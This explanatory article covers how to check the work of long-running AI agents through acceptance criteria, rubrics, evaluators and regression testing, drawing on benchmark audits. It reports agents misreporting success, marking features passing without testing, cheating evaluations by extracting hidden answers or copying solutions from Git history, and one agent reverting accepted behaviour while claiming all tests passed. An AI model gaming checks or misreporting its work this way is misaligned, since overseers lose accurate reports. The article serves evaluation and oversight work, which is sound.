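# Checking the work of long-running AI agents: separate evaluators, regression tests, policy checks and quality gates

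## How long-running agents work and what can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It calls tools such as a command line, a browser or a database, reads the results, and continues until it decides that the task is done. An agent can fix a small bug in ten minutes. The software engineer Osmani (2026) observes in *Long-running Agents* that an agent running for ten hours can take over a whole feature, or a migration that a team has put off for a year and a half. Nobody watches every step of a ten-hour run, so the person who set the task learns how it went mostly from the agent's own closing report, which is unreliable.

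Checking an agent's work means getting evidence about it from tests, the database, written rules, a second model or a person, rather than relying on the agent's own account. Much of the method comes from software testing, and most of the measurements are from coding and customer service, where a program can often determine afterwards what happened.

### One run, from request to "done"

Suppose a small clinic gives an agent a list of a dozen features to add to its appointment website, including online cancellation, reminder emails and a calendar for the doctors. The setup in this example is based on real systems.

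The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the loop itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the harness inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop can run for hundreds of tool calls, and it stops when the model returns a message with no tool call, such as "I added online cancellation."

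Nothing in the loop compares that sentence with the website. The agent may well have run some tests, but the model chose which ones to run and how to interpret the results. The full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and the final reply is called the trajectory.

The prompt grows with every call, but it has to fit in the model's context window. This is the maximum number of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, that one call can hold, input and output together. The window fills up long before the twelfth feature. When the conversation passes a certain token count, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. In a post on harness design, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a more drastic remedy called a context reset, in which the harness clears the history and starts a fresh agent with a written hand-off. Anthropic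 needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early as it neared its limit, and dropped them for Opus 4.5, which largely didn't have this problem. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes more generally that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated.

The agent that builds the ninth feature may no longer have in its context window what happened during the second. Only what is saved in files survives. AI Engineer (2026), the site of a conference series, describes a pattern in which a first agent uses the request to create a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository (which keeps every saved version of the code), a start-up script, and flags that record whether each feature passes its tests. Later sessions read these and continue the work. If an early session marked the cancellation feature as passing because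 of a weak test, every later session inherits that mark.

The agent may also divide the work among subagents, giving one the reminder emails and another the calendar, and getting a report back from each. At Cursor, which makes a coding editor, planning agents issue tasks and can start further planners, while worker agents carry out the tasks, according to Osmani. The main agent must then find out whether its subagents' reports are true, just as the clinic must with the main agent's report.

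### What there is to check, and who or what can check it

The smallest thing to check is a single action, such as a command that would delete the old appointments table. An action can be checked before it does any harm. The next largest is a finished piece of work, such as the cancellation feature. Using the work can reveal faults that looking at it does not. When Anthropic had a single agent build a game maker, the screens looked about right, but the characters in the game did not respond to any input.

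A check can examine the final state, meaning the repository and the database as the run left them, or the trajectory, meaning the steps that led there. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A final-state check, a program that compares the end state with what the task required, can show whether the reservation exists but not how the agent got there. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) distinguishes between whether the task ended correctly and whether the agent followed the protocol in carrying it out. Checking whether the agent followed the protocol requires the trajectory.

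Finally, one can check a new version of the agent. Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, so changing a prompt or tool creates a new version, just as changing the model does.

Anthropic sorts checkers into code, models and people. The table here lists rule engines in a separate row from other code because they check actions, while most test programs check results, and because they fail in different ways.

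| Checker | What it can see | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Program (tests, final-state checks, code analysis) | Any condition that someone has stated exactly; cheap, fast, repeatable | Conditions nobody wrote down; good work in an unexpected form |
| Rule engine | Which actions the agent took, in what order, with what permission | Whether the result is any good; rules too vague to formalise |
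| Evaluator (a separate model or agent that judges the work) | Meaning, style, open-ended quality; with a browser, the running website | Any state it does not open and inspect; its verdicts can vary between runs |
| Human | Whether the work serves its purpose; whether the other checkers are right | Most of a long trajectory, for want of time |

*MANTRA* (2026) shows that a rule engine can catch agents taking steps in the wrong order. Its formal checks on tool calls found that weaker models tended to call a tool that writes data before any tool that reads it. An agent at the clinic would make this mistake if it changed a patient's appointment without first looking it up, even if the new appointment turned out to be correct.

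An evaluator can catch problems that no one thought to write a formal check for, but if it is given only the agent's trajectory, its input mixes the agent's claims with the evidence for them. Anthropic advises calibrating such an evaluator against human judgment. Human judgment is the standard for the other checks too, but it is also the scarcest resource. Osmani lists auditing 24 hours of autonomous activity among the unsolved problems.

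### Two questions, and the words for what goes wrong

The clinic wants to know whether online cancellation works, which is a question about one piece of work. The company that sells the agent wants to know whether next month's version will be worse than this month's, which depends on how each version tends to perform over many runs. People confuse the two questions, partly because both involve tests and the word "regression". Because models vary from run to run, one good result is weak evidence about a version, and a version's good average can't confirm that the clinic's cancellation page works.

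A work regression occurs when a later change by the agent breaks something that worked earlier in the project. For example, the agent adds a new column to the appointments table because the reminder emails need it, and cancellation stops working.

An agent regression occurs when a new version of an agent performs worse than the previous one. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found a clear case in Qwen Code, a command-line coding agent. Two of its releases raised token use by 139% and 182%, yet both passed all of the project's automated checks, which tested whether the software functioned but didn't measure how well the agent did its job or how many tokens it used.

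In a false success, the agent reports success although the end state shows failure. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that confirms an updated reservation and a $686 refund that the database has no record of. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, call the coding version a "silent miss", in which the agent submits its work as complete but the work fails tests that the agent can neither see nor change. False successes can be very common under difficult conditions. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks to make them harder, and four of six text-based agents declared 99–100% of their runs complete. Between 54% and 85% of the runs declared complete had failed. In one, the experimenters forged a success response from the server, and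 the agent stopped without checking the order status. These failure rates should be lower on ordinary tasks.

A procedural violation occurs when an agent skips a step or breaks a rule but still reaches an end state that looks right. *CXBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a run a "corrupt success", and their error types include a missing required check. Advani points out that a run cannot be both a corrupt success and a false success, because a corrupt success passes the final-state check and a false success fails it. A system that checks only the final state will therefore never find a procedural violation.

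The last pair of terms describes errors by the checker. A miss is bad work that a check passes: a test clicks "cancel", finds a confirmation page and approves the feature, while the appointment stays in the database. A false alarm is good work that a check rejects. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) documents one in τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks. A user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the *other* upcoming flights would cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and answered $708, which was correct. The benchmark's program failed it, because the program looked for the figure 1628, a total that included the flights the user had just asked to cancel. (That audit calls the error a false negative. In a study that hunts for failures, such as Advani's, the same error would be a false positive, and the plainer words avoid the muddle.)

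### Why length matters

If each step of a project succeeds with probability p, each depends on all the steps before it, and nobody repairs anything, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, 20 steps all succeed about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. An agent needs a success rate of about 99.5% per step to complete 20 steps nine times in ten.

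Real projects depart from this sum in several ways, and not all in the same direction.

If a check catches a failed step with probability c, and the agent then fixes it with probability r, the step's success rate rises from p to p + (1 − p)cr. With illustrative values of c = 0.8 and r = 0.5, a 95% success rate per step rises to 97%, and the chance that all 20 steps of a run succeed rises from 36% to 54%. But agents cannot be relied on to catch their own failed steps. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure somewhat overstates how well they detected faults, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none.

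An average success rate also hides differences in difficulty between steps. A project with nineteen steps that always succeed and one that always fails also averages 95% per step, but it never finishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a similar pattern in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps only with the tasks that had mixed results.

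Errors also depend on one another. A reminder system built on a broken appointments table will probably be broken too, so failures cluster, and the formula should use the failure rate for steps that start from sound work. Cuadron and Gupta found that a failure rate of 3–6% per request, compounded over 20 coding requests, reproduces the share of projects with no failures, and that requests made on already broken code failed about twice as often.

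### How long agents run now

Runs of several hours are routine in the published accounts. Anthropic's design experiments took up to four hours each. Osmani repeats Anthropic's claim of more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests, and Google advertises a service on which agents run "for days at a time". These are companies' statements about their own products, and the length of a run is not evidence that the work was correct.

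METR's better-known figure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for eight hours.

The recent values are also uncertain. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January (METR, 2026), had 228 tasks, only 31 of them eight hours or longer, and METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours with that suite as unreliable. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the task lengths alone might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol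 in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had exploited the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR published the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In a secondhand account of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than a benchmark. METR concedes much of this. Its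 tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can score, and its agents did worse on messier tasks.

The 50% level is the larger difficulty for someone deciding what to delegate. In a January note by a lead author on the time-horizon work, METR (2026) warns that a horizon of a given number of hours does not mean one can hand over tasks shorter than that, since some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. According to the note, present benchmarks cannot measure horizons at 99% reliability and above. Doing so would take around 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The clinic's 20 dependent steps needed 99.5% reliability, which is in the range that present benchmarks cannot measure.

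## Deciding in advance what counts as finished work

Acceptance criteria are conditions, written before the work starts, that the work must meet to count as done. The clinic's request for online cancellation doesn't specify whether a patient may cancel ten minutes before the appointment, or whether the calendar offers the free slot to someone else. If nobody decides this before the agent starts, the agent will decide, and the clinic will have to judge the result against expectations it never wrote down. Criteria written afterwards easily end up describing whatever the agent built. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret edge cases differently, and that writing the tests resolves the difference.

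### From a vague request to six criteria

Descript, a company whose agent edits videos, built its checks around three demands: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. These demands suit the clinic too. "Do what I asked" becomes a set of behaviours that someone can observe, and "don't break things" becomes a set of limits on what may change. "Do it well" usually needs a rubric, a list of statements about the work that an evaluator or a person marks as met or not met.

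For the request "let patients cancel online", the clinic might arrive at these six criteria.

| Criterion | Checker |
|---|---|
| 1. A logged-in patient cancels an appointment two days ahead. The database then lists it as cancelled, and the calendar offers the slot again. | Program that operates a browser, followed by a final-state check |
| 2. Less than 24 hours before the appointment, the page refuses the cancellation and shows the clinic's phone number. | The same program with a different date |
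| 3. A patient who submits another patient's appointment number changes nothing. | Program |
| 4. Booking and login work as before. | The existing tests, run on the new code |
| 5. The agent alters no real appointment and edits no existing test. | Rule engine on the tool calls; comparison of database and test files before and after |
| 6. The confirmation message gives the doctor and the date, explains how to rebook, and makes sense to a patient on first reading. | Evaluator with a rubric; the receptionist reads a few messages |

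The 24-hour limit is not in the request. Only the clinic can set it, and the exercise is useful partly because it leads the clinic to make such decisions earlier.

Rows 1 and 4 follow a pattern from SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives agents real bug reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem has two sets of tests, and a solution must pass both. The first set fails on the original code and passes after a correct fix. The second set passes before the fix and should still pass afterward, which checks whether the fix broke something else.

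It helps to run the new tests on the old website before the agent starts. Row 1 should fail, and if it passes, it isn't testing cancellation. Row 3 will pass because nobody can cancel anything yet, so that result means little until row 1 passes too. Row 2 fails only because it requires the phone number as well as a refusal. If it checked only for a refusal, it would pass before the agent had done any work.

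Row 2 is there because a page that cancels everything would pass a suite that tests only successful cancellations. Anthropic had this problem with web search, and had to test both queries that called for a search and queries that didn't, to stop the model from searching needlessly without discouraging it from research.

Anthropic also recommends wording criteria so that two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict. "Makes sense to a patient on first reading" probably doesn't meet that standard. The clinic could split row 6 so that a program checks the doctor and the date, and the evaluator judges only readability, with one or two examples of messages that fail. Anthropic also recommends a reference solution, which is an output already known to work that should pass every check. If it fails, there is a mistake in the criteria or in the program that applies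 them.

Row 5 concerns how the agent worked. Anthropic warns against checking that an agent made a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that nobody anticipated. But its sample checks for a refund agent require a call that verifies the customer's identity. A step is worth requiring if someone would mind its absence even when the result was right. Similarly, a clinic has good reason to care whether the agent experimented on real appointments, but not which file it opened first.

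### Rubrics for results and for procedure

Rubrics are harder to write well than tests, because a vague statement can look reasonable until two people try to apply it. In *SkillForgeBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a method for deriving rubrics from written procedures. They built 842 tasks, each from a different agent skill, which is a folder of instructions and supporting files for one kind of work.

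A reference agent performed each task twice from identical starting files, once with the skill and once without it. A second agent compared the two trajectories and end states, and drafted criteria from the differences. Two human experts then split compound criteria into single ones, removed those about superficial formatting, and reworded vague ones until each had a clear condition for passing. Anyone with a written procedure can use this method, but the comparison can't reveal a requirement that both runs miss, so a person has to notice the gap.

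Completion criteria apply to the files the agent leaves behind, and process criteria apply to its trajectory. In one task, the agent must analyze how far a single country controls the world's nickel supply. One of the task's ten completion criteria requires the policy scenario to state that a quota figure is missing. One of its seven process criteria requires the agent to check the headline market shares against the supplied workbook before reporting them.

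An evaluator marks each of a task's k criteria as met (rᵢ = 1) or not met (rᵢ = 0), and there are two ways to combine the marks:

- loose score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k
- strict score = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

The strict score is 1 only if the work meets every criterion. With the skill available, Claude Opus 4.8 had a loose completion score of 85.7% but a strict score of 40.9%, while the small model Haiku 4.5 had scores of 70.0% and 12.6%. Tasks had about eight completion criteria on average, so if Opus's failures had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have met every criterion on about 30% of them. It did so on 40.9%, which means its failures clustered in some tasks, as they do in long projects.

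Strict process scores were even lower, at 27.7% for Opus and 2.4% for Haiku. One group of process criteria covers whether the agent investigates before acting and verifies the result afterwards. Opus met all the criteria in this group on half the tasks, and Qwen3.5-397B did so on 7%.

A loose score helps a developer see what to improve. For deciding whether to accept the work, the strict score is closer to what the clinic needs, because a cancellation page that meets five of the six criteria may still let patients cancel each other's appointments. Under strict scoring, every item on the list can block the work, so trivial items have to be removed.

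All these scores depend on the evaluator, GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues compared two runs of the evaluator with human judgments on 941 decisions from 50 tasks performed by Opus 4.8. Each run agreed with the humans on about 96% of the decisions, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.90. The two runs disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the humans.

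That is good agreement on single decisions, but strict scoring magnifies small errors. If 3.6% of decisions are disputed, and these are spread at random, about a quarter of tasks with eight criteria contain at least one. On strict process scores, one run of the evaluator gave Opus 26% where humans gave 20%. Changing the evaluator had a far larger effect. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same Opus runs, the strict completion score fell from 52% to 30%, although the ranking of the three agents it judged stayed the same. Li and colleagues compared only GPT-5.5 with humans, so it is unclear to what extent Sonnet was too harsh. A rubric is therefore safer for comparing agents than for setting a fixed pass mark such as "80% of tasks", which loses its meaning once the evaluator changes.

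### Who writes the criteria, who sees them and who may change them

The people closest to the users are best placed to define success, in Anthropic's view. They are also busy, and a complete website has far more behaviours than anyone wants to write out by hand. Anthropic's post of November 2025 on harnesses for long-running agents, the origin of the feature list mentioned earlier, leaves most of the writing to the agent that starts the project. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, which summarises the post, the list is machine-readable and has more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and each marked at the start as not passing. An entry for the clinic could look like this:

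```json
{
  "description": "A patient cancels a future appointment online",
  "steps": [
    "Log in as a test patient with an appointment in two days",
    "Open the appointment and click Cancel",
    "Check that the doctors' calendar offers the slot again"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

A program can count the entries that still read `false`, so a session that stops after the third feature is hard to mistake for a finished project. Another summary, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, reports that models were less likely to accidentally overwrite or corrupt the list in JSON, the format above, than in Markdown. According to Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, the coding agent may edit only the `passes` field, so it cannot make a feature easier by rewriting its description.

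The agent can still set `passes` to `true` without good reason, and Anthropic found that agents did mark features complete without testing them from end to end. Anthropic addressed this by having the agent operate the site through a browser, as a patient would. Some faults could still be missed because the browser tool could not easily see native pop-up alerts. If the clinic's site was supposed to show an "Are you sure?" alert, the agent might not notice that it never appeared.

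A planning agent can write 200 criteria in the time a person takes to write five, but if it misreads the request, the worker will meet every criterion and build the wrong thing. The clinic should read the list before work starts, which takes far less time than auditing the finished site. The evaluator could write the criteria instead, so that the worker doesn't set its own, but it would be guessing at the clinic's wishes as much as a planner would. Anthropic later moved to a planner, a worker and an evaluator, with the worker and evaluator agreeing on criteria before each stage of work. Anthropic calls this agreement a sprint contract.

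It is harder to decide whether the worker should see the criteria. An agent cannot meet a condition it has no way of knowing. Anthropic mentions a flawed task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that asked for a script without saying where to put it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. In *SkillForgeBench*, Opus 4.8's strict completion score was 21.7% without the skill that the criteria came from and 40.9% with it. The skill also contains general know-how, so only part of the gain comes from knowing the requirements.

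If the worker can see the tests, however, it can write code that passes only those tests. The usual solution is to tell the worker the conditions but hide the tests. The clinic's agent should know that patients cannot cancel within 24 hours, but it doesn't need to know that the test uses a Tuesday appointment at 9:15. Hidden tests become more valuable over a long chain of requests, where the tests for each request must also check that earlier features still work.

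The worker should not be able to change the criteria, but it needs a way to report that a criterion is impossible or contradicts another. Otherwise, an honest agent fails and a less scrupulous one gets around the criterion. Anthropic recounts that METR found tasks in its own time-horizon suite that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the scoring program required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored worse than models that ignored it. When a worker reports such a problem, the clinic or the planner can correct the criterion, record the reason, and rerun the check on everything that passed under the old wording.

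### Criteria that reject good work

Even careful people write faulty criteria. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI released in 2024 after three experts had independently reviewed each candidate. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

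In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description never gave. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so even working solutions failed if they used another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. In a typical case, the original change had fixed three bugs and the tests covered all of them, but the description mentioned only one, so models that fixed only that one failed.

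The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work but not tests that accept faulty work, because models tend to pass those.

When tests are faulty, a model may also pass because it remembers details of the project. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

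OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher who made the final judgment classed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers on each, and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks in the same depth.

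This audit also found the opposite error, tests that covered too little of the requested feature. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The best models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, then at least 10% of all tasks were both broken and passed. Tests that covered too little could explain most of these cases.

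Faulty scoring rules can distort results as much as faulty tests. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research, partly because the scoring program rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic treats a task that no run passes as probably broken. Similarly, if an agent on a single project repeatedly fails one criterion while meeting the others around it, the builder can check the criterion before blaming the agent.

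### Criteria that let bad work through

Correct tests can still cover too little of what makes work acceptable. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by AI agents. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They decided whether they would merge each patch into the project and, if not, gave the main reason.

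Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score.

Some rejections were about style and project conventions, which no behavioural test captures. In more serious cases, the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported problem at all, even though every test had passed. METR found the gap in all three projects.

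Agents may still be capable of mergeable work, because the study gave them one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after review. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the quality problems, and the newest model in the sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study does establish that passing the tests and being acceptable to maintainers were different standards in well-tested projects with experienced maintainers, and a small clinic's website will probably have fewer tests than scikit-learn. If somebody will have to maintain the code, the criteria should include a rubric for its quality, and a developer should read at least some of the changes.

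### Criteria that an agent can game

An agent games a criterion when it passes the check without doing the work the check is meant to verify, for example by finding the expected answer instead of computing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved history. Anthropic saw a milder form of this in internal tests, where Claude gained an advantage by reading the Git history left by earlier runs.

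The June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring of cheating runs can change a measurement. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated on the same basic harness. Under METR's usual rule, which scores a cheating run as a failure, the model's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours, R&D World reports. When METR counted the same runs as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because discarding the runs also removed some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement.

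The usual rule of counting detected cheating as failure is the sensible default, but it could still make the 11.3-hour figure wrong. The figure would be too low if the model could have succeeded honestly in some runs where it cheated, and too high if METR missed some cheating and counted those runs as successes.

The final tests should run from a clean copy that the worker cannot reach. The worker's copy of the project should contain neither the solution nor leftovers from earlier attempts. Someone should read the trajectories of a sample of runs that passed, since failed runs attract attention anyway. The criteria should also define cheating, as row 5 of the clinic's table does, because people are strongly tempted to call a shortcut clever after a run that looks successful. Scoring is easier for the clinic than for METR. METR wanted to estimate an ability and had to decide what to infer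 about it from a tainted run, while the clinic only has to decide whether to accept a page. If the agent edited the tests to pass them, the clinic rejects the page and sends the work back.

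## Rechecking earlier work as the agent builds on it

The clinic's cancellation page can pass every test and then break when the agent adds reminder emails. The cancellation tests would reveal this regression only if somebody ran them again, a practice software engineers call regression testing. Agents need regression testing at least as much as people do, because an agent that starts each request in a fresh session has no memory of what earlier requests required.

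### What to run after each change

SWE-bench's names for its two sets of tests are now standard. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested behaviour, and pass-to-pass tests check that earlier behaviour still works. Once the clinic accepts a feature, that feature's fail-to-pass tests become pass-to-pass tests for every later request.

After the third request, the code has to pass the tests for all three requests. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked that the human developers' own code met this condition before giving the same tasks to agents. This ruled out the project's history as the cause if an agent's run then broke an earlier test.

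For each request, the procedure is:

1. Run the whole suite on the current code and save the results. The new tests should fail and the earlier ones should pass.
2. Let the agent work until it submits.
3. Run the new tests and all the earlier ones on a clean copy of the submitted code.
4. Sort the failures. A failing new test means the request isn't finished. An earlier test that passed in step 1 and now fails is a work regression. An earlier test that failed both times is inherited damage.
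5. If anything fails, hold the next request. Give the agent the names of the failing tests, let it repair the work, and return to step 3. After about three failed repairs, restore the last version that passed everything and ask a person.
6. If everything passes, save this version as the new starting point and add the new tests to the suite.

People will be tempted to skip the hold in step 5, because it stops a run that could otherwise continue all night.

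In step 3, an agent could hide a regression by removing the test that exposes it. The grader that Cuadron and Gupta built prevents this by counting a test as passing only if it ran and passed, so skipped, deleted or renamed tests count as failures. The tests should also run where the agent's work cannot alter their results. While building their benchmark, Cuadron and Gupta had a model repair faulty test environments. A later audit found that some repaired environments contained code that changed passing results to failures, which made new tests appear to meet the requirement that they fail before the change. Cuadron and Gupta dropped all 32 affected environments and moved the grader into a separate container.

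Earlier tests often become wrong because a later request deliberately changes the behaviour they check. By the twentieth request in Cuadron and Gupta's projects, the developers' own later changes had made about a quarter of the earlier fail-to-pass tests obsolete. Whoever writes the requests should retire these tests.

Leaving outdated tests in place can do harm. In one project, two accepted requests had ruled out a colon in the program's output, but old tests still expected it. Claude Fable 5 saw these tests fail while working on an unrelated request. It put the colon back, which violated both accepted requests, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

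### Choosing tests when the suite is slow

For a small project, it is easiest to run every test. Cuadron and Gupta's median check took 16 to 17 seconds, and they estimate that each check cost about a tenth of a cent in computing. Calling the model cost an average of about $9 to $22 for a sequence of 20 requests, depending on the model, or roughly 45 cents to $1.10 per request. Neither figure includes the work of writing the tests.

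The clinic's browser tests could eventually take an hour. The clinic could then select tests by impact, running only those that exercise the changed code. To identify them, a program can run each test once and record which functions it executes. After a change, the program looks up the changed functions and the functions that call them, then runs the tests that execute any of these. The full suite still runs at fixed points, such as every night and before a release. If a full run reveals a regression, the clinic has to discard or repair whatever the agent has built since the last full run.

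Whether the map tracks files or functions greatly affects how many tests are rerun. In Cuadron and Gupta's projects, 78% of the developers' changes touched a file that was also touched by the change made five requests earlier, but only 23% used a function or module which that earlier change had introduced. In projects this small, a rule based on files would therefore rerun most of the suite, while a rule based on functions could skip much of it.

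The finer map misses connections other than shared functions. For example, reminders and cancellation may depend on the same database table without sharing a function. Always running a short list of tests for logging in, booking and cancelling covers some of this risk.

Rerunning only the tests for the last few requests is a poor shortcut. When an agent's first failure in a sequence broke an earlier request, the most recent request it broke was typically three requests earlier. But in 35% of these regressions, it broke a request five or more requests earlier.

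### Twenty requests without a check

BOBA-Bench, a benchmark by Cuadron and Gupta, provides the most detailed evidence of what happens when nobody follows this procedure. They cut the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 successive requests. A language model wrote each request's specification from the tests that the human developers had added, and the agent never saw those tests. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous one. After each submission, the grader ran the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, and the next request followed whether or not they passed. The agent didn't learn the results or know that it was working on a chain. Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

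On average, 51% of the attempts ended with code that passed every test. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst at 39%. The study also reports several other success rates, which look inconsistent because each counts something different.

| Success rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 95% | Single requests that start from code known to pass all earlier tests |
| About 91% | Requests inside a chain that cause no new failure |
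| 66–84%, depending on the model | Requests inside a chain after which all tests pass, including those that earlier requests had broken |
| 51% | Chains that pass every test at the end |
| Just under 40% | Chains in which no request ever failed or broke anything |

In the third row, a request within a chain counts as a failure if an earlier fault remains, even if the request itself succeeded. This happened after 18% of requests. The last row is close to the 36% expected when 20 steps each have a 95% chance of success and failures compound. The 51% is higher because agents sometimes repair an earlier fault before the chain ends.

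The choice of harness does not explain the losses. Four models repeated 58 of the chains under three other harnesses, including Codex, and no model completed more chains than it had under the simple harness used in the main experiment.

The projects are all in Python and are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of their first chain. Although the chains have twenty requests, the longest series in which each request relied on code from an earlier one was six requests long in the median chain.

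The specifications are a more serious weakness. Models from three families approved every specification, but no human has reviewed them yet. A model that reran suspicious failures concluded that in 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (17%), the hidden test was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. Flaws in the benchmark therefore probably caused some of the agents' failures, as in the SWE-bench audits. However, nearly all the failed requests were solvable, since another model or attempt completed them from a correct starting point.

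### Verified and unverified foundations

Agents could do badly on chains because their code is hard to build on or contains undetected mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta distinguished between these explanations by giving agents the same request with different existing code to build on.

When the agent's own code and the developers' code had both passed all their tests, agents did about equally well building on either. Across eleven models, success on the next request averaged one point lower on the agent's own code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. This comparison covers only stretches where the agent got every earlier request right, with retries. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects had no such stretch, so the comparison is weak evidence about the code that agents write when they struggle. The same selection probably makes the 95% in the table somewhat too high.

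An undetected mistake made a much larger difference. After such a mistake, the share of agents failing the next request's own tests rose by an average of 18 percentage points across five models. This was partly because the requests that followed a mistake were harder, so Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models try the same requests starting from the developers' code.

| Model | Failed after its own undetected mistake | Failed the same requests on the developers' code |
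|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

For Fable 5, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. For the other two models it does not.

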